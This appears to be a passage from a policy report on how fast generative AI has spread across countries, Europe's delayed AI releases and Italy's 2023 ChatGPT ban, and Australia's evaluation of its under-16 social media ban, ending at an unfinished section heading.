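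### How many people use AI

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each of 147 economies who used a generative AI product during a given period. In the first quarter of 2026 the share was 17.8 percent worldwide, 27.5 percent in the Global North and 15.4 percent in the Global South. Microsoft updated the estimates in September. A September 2026 report by RYT9, a Thai news site, and 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), on a Chinese one, give figures for the second quarter:

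| Economy | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| France | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| United Kingdom | 42.2% | 43.7% |
| South Korea | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Japan | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| Thailand | 12.4% | 13.4% |
| World | 17.8% | 18.8% |

The United States, home to the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, ranks only 21st. Economists can use the United States as the benchmark when they measure how far countries lag in using older technologies, but it trails other countries in using chatbots. American officials who want to know what happens when most adults use AI could look at Singapore or the United Arab Emirates, though both are small, rich and unlike most of the United States.

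Income explains only part of the ranking. South Africa's rate of use was 23.1 percent in the first quarter, according to IT-Online, slightly higher than Japan's. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts use at probably below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Microsoft's averages also imply that most AI users already live in the Global South. About four fifths of working-age people must live there for the world average to be 18.8 percent, and at 16.2 percent use, they make up roughly two thirds of all users. A harm that affects the same share of users everywhere would therefore hurt more people in the South than in the North, even though a smaller part of the South's population uses AI.

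Much of the gap comes from unequal internet access. In the first quarter, there were about 31 AI users for every 100 internet users in the North and 23 in the South. If the same share of people were online in the South as in the North, and the South's rate of AI use among internet users stayed the same, use there would rise from 15.4 to about 21 percent, closing roughly half the gap. This estimate is partly circular, however, because Microsoft adjusts its figures for internet use.

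### How far to trust the country figures

Microsoft estimates AI use by scaling up anonymous usage data from its own products to the whole population, adjusting for the devices and operating systems people use. The estimate depends heavily on that adjustment in countries where most people go online with an Android phone. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that countries with too little data get the average for their region, which is why several countries in sub-Saharan Africa have identical figures. It also warns that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

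Survey data provide an independent check on Microsoft's figures in Europe. In 2025 Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, asked people aged 16 to 74 whether they had used generative AI in the previous three months. Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, reports the results for 16 countries. In Hungary, 29.6 percent said yes, almost the same as Microsoft's 29.8 percent for the second half of the year. Microsoft's figure is four percentage points higher than the survey's for Spain and eight points lower for Austria.

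The gap is much larger for Greece. The survey found that 44.1 percent of Greeks used AI, which would have put Greece fifth in Microsoft's ranking. But Greece was not among Microsoft's top 25 economies, the last of which was Italy at 27.8 percent. The different age ranges are unlikely to explain the discrepancy, because the survey includes people in their late sixties and early seventies, who probably use AI less. An error of ten points or more for one country barely affects the broad contrast between North and South, but it makes that country's exact rank almost meaningless.

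Watanabe also used the survey to ask whether AI is spreading more evenly within countries than the internet did. For each country, he compared AI use in 2025 with internet use in an earlier year when a similar share of people were online. In Spain, 37.9 percent of people used AI in 2025, and 36.6 percent used the internet in 2003. The gap in use between the most and least educated people there was 30 percentage points for AI and 56 for the internet. Across the 16 countries, the median gap was 28.6 points for AI and 56.4 for the internet.

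Part of the difference comes from changes in the population. Europeans are better educated than they were twenty years ago, and the group with little education includes teenagers still at school, who use AI heavily. In the few countries where Watanabe could take education levels into account, the AI gap was only about 10 points smaller. The comparison also leaves out most countries that took up the internet early, because the internet was already more common there in the first survey than AI is now.

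### One company's users

Data from AI companies are more precise than Microsoft's estimates but cover only their own products. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the head of OpenAI's Indian business said India had more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country and that their number had doubled since January. OpenAI has given no recent total for India, but in February it counted more than 100 million weekly users there, about 7 percent of the population. India can therefore be the largest market even if most Indians have never used ChatGPT.

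Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, is much more concentrated in rich countries. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, divide each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people:

**usage index = share of Claude use ÷ share of working-age population**

On an index of Claude use relative to population, a country scores 1 if its share of use matches its share of population. In August 2025 Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.57, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2, so Singapore used Claude about 17 times as much per person as India. The index counts conversations, so one programmer who uses Claude all day can add more to a country's score than many people who each try it once.

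People in different countries also used Claude for different things. More than half of its use in India was for writing software, compared with about a third worldwide. In countries with high use, the uses were more varied and included education and science.

### Is the gap widening or narrowing?

Microsoft reports that the gap between North and South is widening, while OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that it is closing. Both can be right because the two companies measure the gap differently.

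Suppose AI use rises from 30 to 36 percent in a rich country and from 5 to 8 percent in a poor one. The gap widens from 25 percentage points to 28. But use grows by 20 percent in the rich country and by 60 percent in the poor one, so the poor country's rate rises from a sixth of the rich country's to more than a fifth.

Microsoft measures the spread in percentage points, while OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) compares the number of weekly users in each region with that region's number in July 2023. OpenAI's paper finds the fastest growth in Africa, Asia and less developed countries generally, but where there were very few users to begin with, the number can grow many times over and still be far behind other regions.

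OpenAI based its August claim on a ranking of countries by ChatGPT messages per person, in which it found that Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica had climbed most in the second quarter of 2026. A country can climb the ranking by overtaking those just above it, even while the gap between it and the top countries grows. OpenAI also highlighted the rise of Australia, which was already a rich country.

Differences in arithmetic do not explain everything, though. Microsoft's own figures allow both calculations:

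| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap (points) | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft said in May that use was growing more than twice as fast in the North as in the South, based on rises of 2.8 percentage points in the North and 1.3 in the South. In relative terms, use grew by 11 percent in the North and 9 percent in the South. The North's rate stayed at about 1.75 times the South's over the year, and the small dip in the last quarter could be due to rounding. On this evidence, the South is neither catching up nor falling much further behind in relative terms.

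The rest of the disagreement probably comes from what OpenAI leaves out. It counts only accounts that individuals manage themselves. When a company in Germany moves its staff from personal accounts to a company plan, their messages disappear from the data, and Germany seems to use ChatGPT less. People in rich countries may also have switched to rival chatbots more than people in poorer ones. Either would make poorer countries appear to catch up, although OpenAI also misses Africans who chose DeepSeek. Microsoft's series is better for judging whether AI is spreading evenly, despite its errors, because it tries to cover every product.

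### How many years behind is the South?

The usage lag for AI is the time since the North used it as much as the South does now. The South reached 16.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft's series begins with the first half of 2025, when the North was already at 22.9 percent, so the North must have passed 16.2 percent earlier. It can't have done so before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when hardly anyone used generative AI. The lag can therefore only be bounded:

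**more than June 2026 − June 2025 = 1 year**

**less than June 2026 − November 2022 = about 3.6 years**

A rough estimate within that range is about two years. If use in the North grew steadily from zero at ChatGPT's launch to 22.9 percent in June 2025, it passed 16.2 percent around September 2024, so the lag is about 1.75 years. If it grew before June 2025 at the pace of the following year, it passed 16.2 percent in May 2024, and the lag is slightly more than two years. For cars in 1990, the average country lagged the United States by 66 years.

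However, the South may take longer than two years to reach the North's present level. Use in the South rose by 3.1 percentage points in the year to June 2026 and is still 12.6 points below that level. Reaching it would take about four years at that pace, or a little under three if use keeps growing by the same percentage each year. The lag will probably lengthen, as it would for any two groups that start together and grow at different speeds.

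A lag of two to four years between adoption in the Global North and the Global South leaves southern countries very little time to gather evidence from the North and pass a law. By comparison, the study of Facebook and students' mental health appeared 16 years after the site opened to the public.

Even this short buffer helps only with harms that grow with the number of users, such as most pupils in a school system no longer writing their own essays. But an individual in Lagos who asks a chatbot for medical advice today gets the same answer, with the same mistakes, as someone in London. Nigeria's low rate of use means that fewer people are exposed to those mistakes, though those who are have no more warning than anyone in London.

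The averages hide large differences between countries. South Korea was probably at about 26 percent in the first half of 2025 and reached 40.6 percent a year later, only about six months after New Zealand had reached that level. A government counting on a lag of several years could see most of that lag disappear within a year, especially if a new model suddenly works well in the local language.

### Is this faster than earlier technologies?

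Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* calls AI the fastest-spreading technology in human history, with more than 1.2 billion users in under three years. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, conclude that its spread through American workplaces has been fast but not without precedent. They start the clock for each technology at its first usable product:

| Technology | Clock starts | Use at work in the United States |
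|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1896, the power line from Niagara | Motors supplied a tenth of factory power after 8 years |
| Personal computer | 1977, the Apple II and its rivals | 25% of workers after 7 years, 46% after 16 |
| Internet | 1995, opening to commercial use | 16% after 2 years, 42% after 6 |
| Generative AI | 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 | 33% after 5 years, 45% after 7 |

By this measure, AI has spread about as fast as the internet and much faster than the personal computer. The pattern for use at home looks similar. Between 39 and 45 percent of American adults used generative AI in its fifth and sixth years. Home internet access reached that share of households in its fifth year, personal computers in their 22nd and electricity in its 26th.

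The result depends heavily on the starting date. GPT-2 could write a few plausible paragraphs, but hardly anyone outside AI research used it. Counting from ChatGPT instead removes 3.7 years, so that AI reached 45 percent of workers in about three and a half years, much faster than the internet. Appel and colleagues say that AI achieved in two years what took the internet about five, so they must be using a similarly late starting date. But if AI is counted from a later date, the computer should be too. Counted from the IBM PC of 1981, which Esposito and Zhang treat as the equivalent of ChatGPT, computers reached 25 percent of workers in three years. AI is still faster by this measure, but by less than is usually claimed.

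These figures are all for the United States, so they show how fast a technology spreads within one country. How much time a country has to learn from earlier adopters depends on how long after them it gets the technology. American offices took up the internet almost as quickly as they took up AI, but the internet reached the average country about six years after its invention. With AI, Americans and most other people started in the same week. The loss of this delay between countries is more unusual than the speed at which any one country has adopted AI.

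### Slow change inside organisations

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's most important effects will take decades, as those of electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. AI companies can invent methods quickly, but the last step depends on training, contracts, laws and habits, which a better model does little to speed up. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, organisations and regulators also want proof before they let AI make a decision.

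In the classic example, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came when they redesigned the whole building, which they could do once each machine had its own motor and no longer had to line up along a single turning shaft. On this view, a lawyer who asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter is at the same stage as those owners before the redesign.

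Company figures give this argument some support. The US Census Bureau found that 3.7 percent of businesses with employees used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and 10 percent did in October 2025. It then began asking about the use of AI in any part of the business, and that share rose from 17 percent to 24 percent by October 2026. Almost four years after ChatGPT's launch, three quarters of American employers still reported not using AI. Most businesses are small, though, and larger ones are more likely to use AI, so the share of workers whose employer uses it must be higher than 24 percent.

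For companies that use AI, gathering the information the model needs is often a bigger obstacle than the model itself. Appel and colleagues studied businesses that connect their own software to Claude and found that complex tasks require a lot of background information. In many firms, that information is scattered across old databases or known only to a few employees, and collecting it can require expensive changes to records and procedures.

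Payroll data also fit gradual change better than sudden change. In Esposito and Zhang's economic model, a large improvement in AI that every company could use at once would cut paid working hours by about 4.6 percent almost immediately. If the same improvement spread over seven years, hours would fall by about a quarter of a percent before recovering. American data up to March 2026 show no sudden drop, and industries where AI could do more of the work have not clearly lost more jobs than others. Esposito and Zhang point out that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on employment. Other researchers have found job losses among young workers in a few occupations, but these could be too small to show up in a whole industry's payroll.

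The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also finds that countries differ sharply in their ability to turn access to AI into productivity and better public services. Electricity, data, skills, management and institutions are all weak points. A clerk in a ministry that keeps its land records on paper can use a chatbot to draft a letter, but not to check who owns a field.

### How fast is use deepening?

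The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI's abilities and the intensity of its use are both growing much faster than electricity's did. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably do some programming jobs that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Agents have improved a great deal since. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory around itself, an AI agent may be able to do part of the reorganising, for instance by putting a firm's old records in order or by working with its existing software as an employee would.

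Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied companies that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organisations. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the amount of text ChatGPT produced for these companies grew about sevenfold. It grew nearly fourfold among companies that had signed up by June 2025, so about half of the growth came from existing customers using AI more.

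This is strong evidence that use is deepening, but it has limits. OpenAI employs or paid everyone who wrote the study. The study covers the companies keenest to buy, and the American ones listed on the stock market were larger and spent more on research than other listed companies. The amount of text is also an imperfect measure of work, because a model can write longer answers without doing more for the company. Chatterji and colleagues say that companies are still learning how to fit AI into their work.

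Software work has changed faster than any other kind. Microsoft reports that AI agents contributed to about 83,000 accepted changes on GitHub, its code-sharing service, in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026. But software is unusually easy to change because a program can be tested in seconds, a bad change can be undone, and in most countries nobody needs a licence to write code. Hospitals and courts have none of these advantages, so we can infer little from GitHub's growth about how soon they will change.

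Some employees also start using AI before their employers adopt it. Esposito and Zhang report that 45 percent of employed Americans used generative AI for their jobs by the second quarter of 2026, far above the share of businesses that said they used it. The two surveys count different things, but some of the difference probably comes from people using AI without any decision by the company. Some harms, such as confidential files pasted into a chatbot or invented facts in a report, can therefore occur before a company reorganises its work. Harms from a bank letting AI decide who gets a loan can occur only after the bank changes its procedures.

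On the evidence so far, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that most organisations have changed little. Their forecast that change will take decades is harder to defend, because use within early-adopting companies has been multiplying in months. Hospitals and ministries could still take many years longer than software companies, and the order in which they change will vary by country. If so, a health ministry could see how AI diagnosis works in foreign hospitals before allowing it at home, even though its citizens have been asking chatbots about their symptoms since 2022.

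## Late AI releases in Europe and Italy's ChatGPT ban

Although chatbots reached most countries at the same time, American companies have sometimes launched a new model at home and held it back from the European Union (EU). In 2023, Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT off the market for four weeks, after Italians had been using it for four months. European governments have far more staff and money than the governments of most countries that got cars or electricity late, so if any government can learn from a short delay, they should be able to.

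### How often Europe waits

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 releases of large language models, the kind behind chatbots. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made these releases between June 2018 and May 2026. Measured against the US release dates, 11 percent arrived late or not at all in the EU, and 7 percent did in the UK.

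Meta held back the most, about 26 percent of its releases in the EU and 15 percent in the UK. The UK never waited for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall ability. The EU waited once, for 71 days in 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was unavailable there on Anthropic's website. European developers could still build Opus into their products from the first day, so some Europeans may have used it through those products.

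GovAI's summary gives no typical length for a delay, but the interruptions with known dates lasted between a month and a year. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives the dates for Bard, Google's first chatbot, and Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) gives those for Meta.

| What Europeans waited for | Where | How long |
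|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, after the regulator's order | Italy | 28 days (March–April 2023) |
| Claude 3 Opus on the web | EU | 71 days (2024) |
| Google's Bard | EU | Nearly 4 months (to July 2023) |
| Meta's training of AI on Europeans' public posts | EU and its closest partners | About 11 months (June 2024–May 2025) |

Europeans waited 71 days for Opus. Cars took 39 years to reach the average country, 200 times as long, and the internet took about six years, or 30 times as long. The harm from thalidomide was unusually easy to see, but tracing it to the drug still took about four years. In 71 days, a regulator could learn whether a new model crashes or insults people, but could hardly learn whether it makes pupils worse at writing.

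These waits also applied only to particular products. Europeans who couldn't use Claude 3 Opus could still use ChatGPT, so the waits gave European governments no period when Americans had chatbots and their own citizens didn't. At most, those governments could have watched what one new model added to the chatbots already in use.

Even these short delays have become rarer. GovAI found no publicly released model that companies delayed or withheld from the EU or UK in the first five months of 2026. Companies may have become better at complying with the law or keener to sell everywhere, and regulators have explained more clearly how privacy law applies to AI. However, some recent models went only to selected organisations, and US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model, which had been widely available. GovAI suggests that American security concerns may now keep more AI from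 Europeans than European regulation does.

### Why companies held models back

The study lists 68 cases of delay or non-release, apparently counting a model twice if it was late in both the EU and the UK. GovAI tentatively names regulation as the main cause of 56. In another nine, the main cause seems to have been something else, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for European languages. GovAI based these judgments on public sources, which can include a company's own explanation, and a company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it.

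The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 privacy law, delayed releases more often than any other law, particularly through its effect on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video met more obstacles than text-only models. CEPA, a think tank, reports that Google postponed Bard after Ireland's data protection authority raised concerns.

The UK kept much the same privacy law after leaving the EU, yet had fewer delays in AI releases. GovAI attributes the difference to tougher enforcement in the EU and slower guidance there on what the law requires of language models. If so, the EU could have had some of these models sooner by explaining its privacy law earlier, without weakening it.

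Companies have blamed other laws as well. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), Apple cited the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, and OpenAI's delays were attributed to the AI Act. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025. GovAI's study also did not cover Apple's products, so it misses some of the delayed releases in Europe.

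### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. According to its press release, reproduced in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023), OpenAI gave no information to the people whose data it collected and seemed to have no legal basis for training its models on that data. The Garante also objected that ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about people. OpenAI faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover if it did not report within 20 days what it had done to comply.

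OpenAI closed the service to Italians on 31 March, although the order had not mentioned doing so. The two sides met by video on 5 April, and six days later the Garante set out its terms for suspending the order. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine measures, seven of them due by the end of April. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data for training, let people object to this use, and correct or erase false statements about them. To train on users' conversations, it could no longer rely on its contract with them and needed either their consent or a "legitimate interest", which the GDPR accepts in place of consent if a company's reasons are strong enough. It also had to ask Italian users their age.

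ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, OpenAI had expanded its privacy policy, added ways to get false information erased and given all European users a form to keep their chats out of training. People in France and Germany, where ChatGPT had stayed available, therefore got the form too. The age check was weaker than the other changes because it relied on the age users typed in. The Garante had given OpenAI until mid-May to start a campaign in the Italian media about people's rights, and until the end of May to propose a better age check.

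### The fine and the Rome court

The Garante kept investigating and, in its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis, informed people poorly, failed to report the March 2023 breach to the Garante and lacked proper age checks. OpenAI had also not run the media campaign the Garante required in 2023.

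In March 2026 the Rome court (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) annulled the whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains the reasoning. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in a European country answers mainly to that country's authority. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. It set up an Irish company four days after the breach, and Ireland's authority recognised that company as OpenAI's European base in February 2024. The court held that any unfinished case had to move to Ireland at that point, even if the alleged offences were older. The Garante reached its decision almost nine months later.

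Other European authorities had already sent Ireland their files on OpenAI. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, the Italian fine had been the only final decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch period. More than three years after the ban, Europe therefore had no ruling in force on whether OpenAI had launched ChatGPT lawfully.

### What economists learned from the ban

The ban suddenly removed ChatGPT from Italy while neighbouring countries still had it. This let several teams of researchers compare changes in Italy with changes elsewhere, much as other economists had compared colleges with and without Facebook.

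*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compares the output of more than 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Italian programmers' overall output did not change significantly, though they closed fewer reported problems. Less experienced Italian users, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on the first two working days after the ban, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. ChatGPT may have been distracting beginners or giving them code whose faults they couldn't recognise.

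An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), used hourly data on some 8,000 professional users and reported that Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two working days. This large effect disappeared with a bigger sample and different measures, which is a reason to be careful with any single estimate from the ban.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal over a much longer period, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4 percent and the use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. When ChatGPT came back, developers reviewed and discussed one another's work 9.6 percent more. If the number of contributions is a fair measure of work, someone who worked 20 days during the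 ban would have lost a little over one day's work.

In this study, beginners' productivity suffered most from the ban, which is the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few, because programmers design, write and test software over weeks. Both results could be right if beginners briefly worked better without ChatGPT and then missed its help. Kreitmeir and Raschky did find that this benefit shrank after the second day.

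Bertomeu and colleagues found that the Italian companies most exposed to ChatGPT lost around 9 percent of their market value during the ban, relative to less exposed companies. Small and new companies lost more, but the Italian market as a whole did not move significantly. Losing access to ChatGPT for four weeks could hardly reduce a company's lifetime profits by 9 percent, and the share prices also didn't recover in the two months after it returned. Investors may have feared further regulation, as Bertomeu and colleagues suggest, or something else may have hurt these companies that month.

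The same four economists have firmer evidence on financial analysts, because they could compare Italian and foreign analysts who covered the same company. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), they report that analysts in Italy used AI less and issued fewer forecasts during the ban, and that forecasts became less accurate. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews* (2025), Gu and Spann compared TripAdvisor reviews of hotels in Italy, Germany and France, and concluded that access to ChatGPT increases the number of reviews people write on desktop computers.

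Some Italians found other ways to use ChatGPT during the ban, so these studies may understate the effect of losing it completely. A harder problem is that only one country had a ban, so even a study of 88,022 developers can't easily separate the ban's effects from those of anything else that affected Italy in April 2023.

The studies also measured work, share prices and reviews, whereas the Garante had acted over privacy, false statements about people and the protection of children. They therefore give some evidence of ChatGPT's value to its users, but none about the harms used to justify the ban.

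### What Europe gained

The clearest gains were changes to products. Cross-Border Data Forum argues that OpenAI changed ChatGPT because a regulator forced it to, well before any fine. Meta's case supports this. In June 2024, after talks with the Irish authority, Meta paused its plan to train AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts in Europe. It resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, easier ways to object and technical measures to remove identifying details. The Irish authority also took X to court in August 2024 over its use of Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

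Europe got less legal clarity than these cases might suggest. The board of European data protection authorities published an opinion on AI training in December 2024, at Ireland's request. It was the first guidance to cover the whole EU, but it came 20 months after the Italian ban and is not a court ruling. PPC Land reports that national authorities still disagree about which legal grounds companies can use for training. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR to settle the matter. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reported that the European Parliament was considering the Commission's wider package of changes.

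### What critics say it cost

In *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023), Jeremy Bertomeu, an economist who studied the ban, complains that the Garante consulted neither elected officials nor the people affected, and did not weigh costs against benefits. Italy's deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, worried that Italian companies and start-ups would fall behind those in the rest of Europe. The Garante was enforcing a law that elected politicians had already passed, so it did not need a new mandate. But it chose an emergency order over a slower investigation, and an estimate of what users would lose could have informed that choice.

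In Markeviciute's article, John Lidiard, one of the GovAI researchers, makes the milder request that officials count late access to AI among a rule's drawbacks when they write or apply it. A Meta executive, quoted by Taylor Wessing, said European regulation can also slow the launch of safety tools.

Waiting 71 days for one chatbot while others are available probably does little harm to an ordinary user. The harm is greater for a company whose product depends on a feature no other model has, and greater still if the model never arrives.

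### Did regulators watch what happened elsewhere?

Nothing in the orders, the accounts of the court case or the research on these delays suggests that a European regulator used a delay to study AI's effects in other countries. The Garante did not ask for such evidence in any of its nine measures. It tied ChatGPT's return to OpenAI's compliance, and would have allowed it after four days instead of four weeks if OpenAI had complied by then.

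Ireland had the best opportunity to learn from other countries. For most of a year, its data protection authority could have investigated whether models trained on people's posts outside Europe were revealing personal details. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, it spent the pause getting a legal opinion while Meta revised its plans. That was reasonable, because the GDPR requires a company to have a lawful basis for using someone's data whether or not the use does visible damage. The American drug regulator, by contrast, had to decide whether thalidomide was safe, so injuries in Europe were directly relevant to its decision.

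Regulators paid attention to one another. Within weeks of Italy's action, the European board set up a ChatGPT task force, and authorities in Spain, France, Poland and several German states opened investigations that spring. Some might have investigated anyway, since France had received at least five complaints. They could learn from Italy's case how to argue against ChatGPT legally and that OpenAI would negotiate, but not how ChatGPT affected people.

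Italy could go first only because OpenAI had no European base at the time. Ireland's authority now leads oversight of OpenAI for 30 countries. That spares the company 30 separate investigations, but it also makes it less likely that one country will try a stricter rule while its neighbours watch the results.

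## Australia's age limit and US state AI laws: testing rules after a technology is everywhere

Countries that get a technology at the same time can still learn from one another if they try different rules and someone measures the results. Other regulators learned little from Italy's ChatGPT ban about the chatbot's effects on people, partly because nobody had planned it as a test. Australia planned a test of its social media law, which in December 2025 made it the first country to bar children under 16 from having accounts. Its regulator surveyed thousands of families just before the law took effect so that it could question them again afterwards.

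By then, about 86 percent of Australians aged 10 to 15 were already using social media. Most citizens can already use AI too, so Australia's experience is a useful guide to what governments could learn from rules on AI.

### What Australia's law requires

The law applies to companies, so children and parents face no penalty. Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from having accounts. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, considers that the law covers ten services, including Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Companies can choose how to check ages, though the regulator told them that asking users their age isn't enough. Children can still watch or read anything that doesn't require an account.

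The platforms told the regulator that they had removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, and more than 300,000 others by early March. The eSafety Commissioner's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) warns against reading these as numbers of children, because one child may have accounts on several platforms and some of the accounts were no longer in use.

Companies that systematically fail to comply with the ban can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, about 35 million US dollars. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports that the government announced plans in June 2026 to double the maximum. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that month that the ban was too easy to avoid (South China Morning Post, *Australia PM*, 2026).

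Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, seems to have removed accounts much faster after the government stepped up its threats. Meta (2026) reported removing just over 750,000 accounts by the end of June, 500,000 of them before the law took effect. By 6 December the total was 1,536,000, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). Meta had removed about 250,000 accounts in the law's first six and a half months and almost 800,000 in the next five. Better detection could also explain the increase, and some of the accounts removed later may belong to children who had signed up again.

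Enforcement has been slow. In March the regulator was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and it hoped to decide some cases by the middle of the year. In October the communications minister, Anika Wells, announced that Australia would take the five platforms to court, according to The News International's *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16 social media ban* (2026). To win, the regulator has to show what else each platform could have done and what those steps would have cost. The law itself is also in doubt. In November Australia's highest court heard challenges to it, including one from the message board Reddit. A government lawyer defended the ban as a modest and justified curb on political expression.

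### What three months of data revealed

The regulator's evaluation follows the same families for two years. It surveyed more than 4,000 of them in November and December 2025 and about 1,000 of those again in March and April 2026, according to the Stanford Social Media Lab's *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In*. The lab helped to design the study. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives the first results:

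| Measure | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children using social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who agree that most children their age use it | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who agree that those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used it in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |

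Among children who still had an account, 50.2 percent said the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, 18.2 percent said it had guessed their age wrongly, and 37.1 percent had listed their age as 16 or over. Few had needed a more technical workaround, such as software that hides a user's country.

An earlier survey of 898 parents had suggested a much larger fall in the share of children with accounts, from 49.7 to 31.3 percent. It included children as young as eight, which may explain some of the difference. It also relied on what parents knew, and the later study found that a third of parents were unaware of their child's recent use. Parents' reports probably made the law look more effective than it was.

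Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing or offline activities. But they used messaging services and online games more often, and the share using Reddit rose from 6.1 to 9.4 percent, even though the regulator counts it as a restricted platform. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early insights from eSafety’s comprehensive evaluation project* says it is too soon to judge whether the law has achieved its aims. The regulator scheduled further surveys for the middle and end of 2026 and the end of 2027, and will publish findings into 2028.

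A smaller independent study, *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16. The two groups are much alike, except that the law covers only the younger one. If the law reduces social media use, use should jump at the 16th birthday. Three months after the law took effect, the study found no clear evidence of such a jump among 408 teenagers.

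This is weak evidence that the law had no effect, because the study could reliably detect only a very large one. Barnes and colleagues had calculated that 450 teenagers would give them an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use between those just under and just over 16. They could easily have missed a gap of 10 or 15 points.

Their figures for whole age groups look more favourable to the law. The share using social media every day fell from 78 to 69 percent among those aged 14 and 15, while it rose from 80 to 89 percent among those over 16. Comparing the two changes, as economists did with Facebook and colleges, gives:

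**(69 − 78) − (89 − 80) = −18 percentage points**

But the groups were small, and teenagers over 16 may have been increasing their use anyway. Daily use among 12- and 13-year-olds hardly changed, although the law covers them too.

Neither method would fully capture the benefit many supporters hope for, that children will feel less need to be online once their friends are offline. Because 15- and 16-year-olds in the same class share a social life, a law that made social media less important to the whole class could reduce use on both sides of the 16th birthday and leave no jump to detect. A smaller share of children now think that everyone their age is online, or that those without accounts are missing out, which is a small early sign of such an effect.

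### Ten governments that didn't wait

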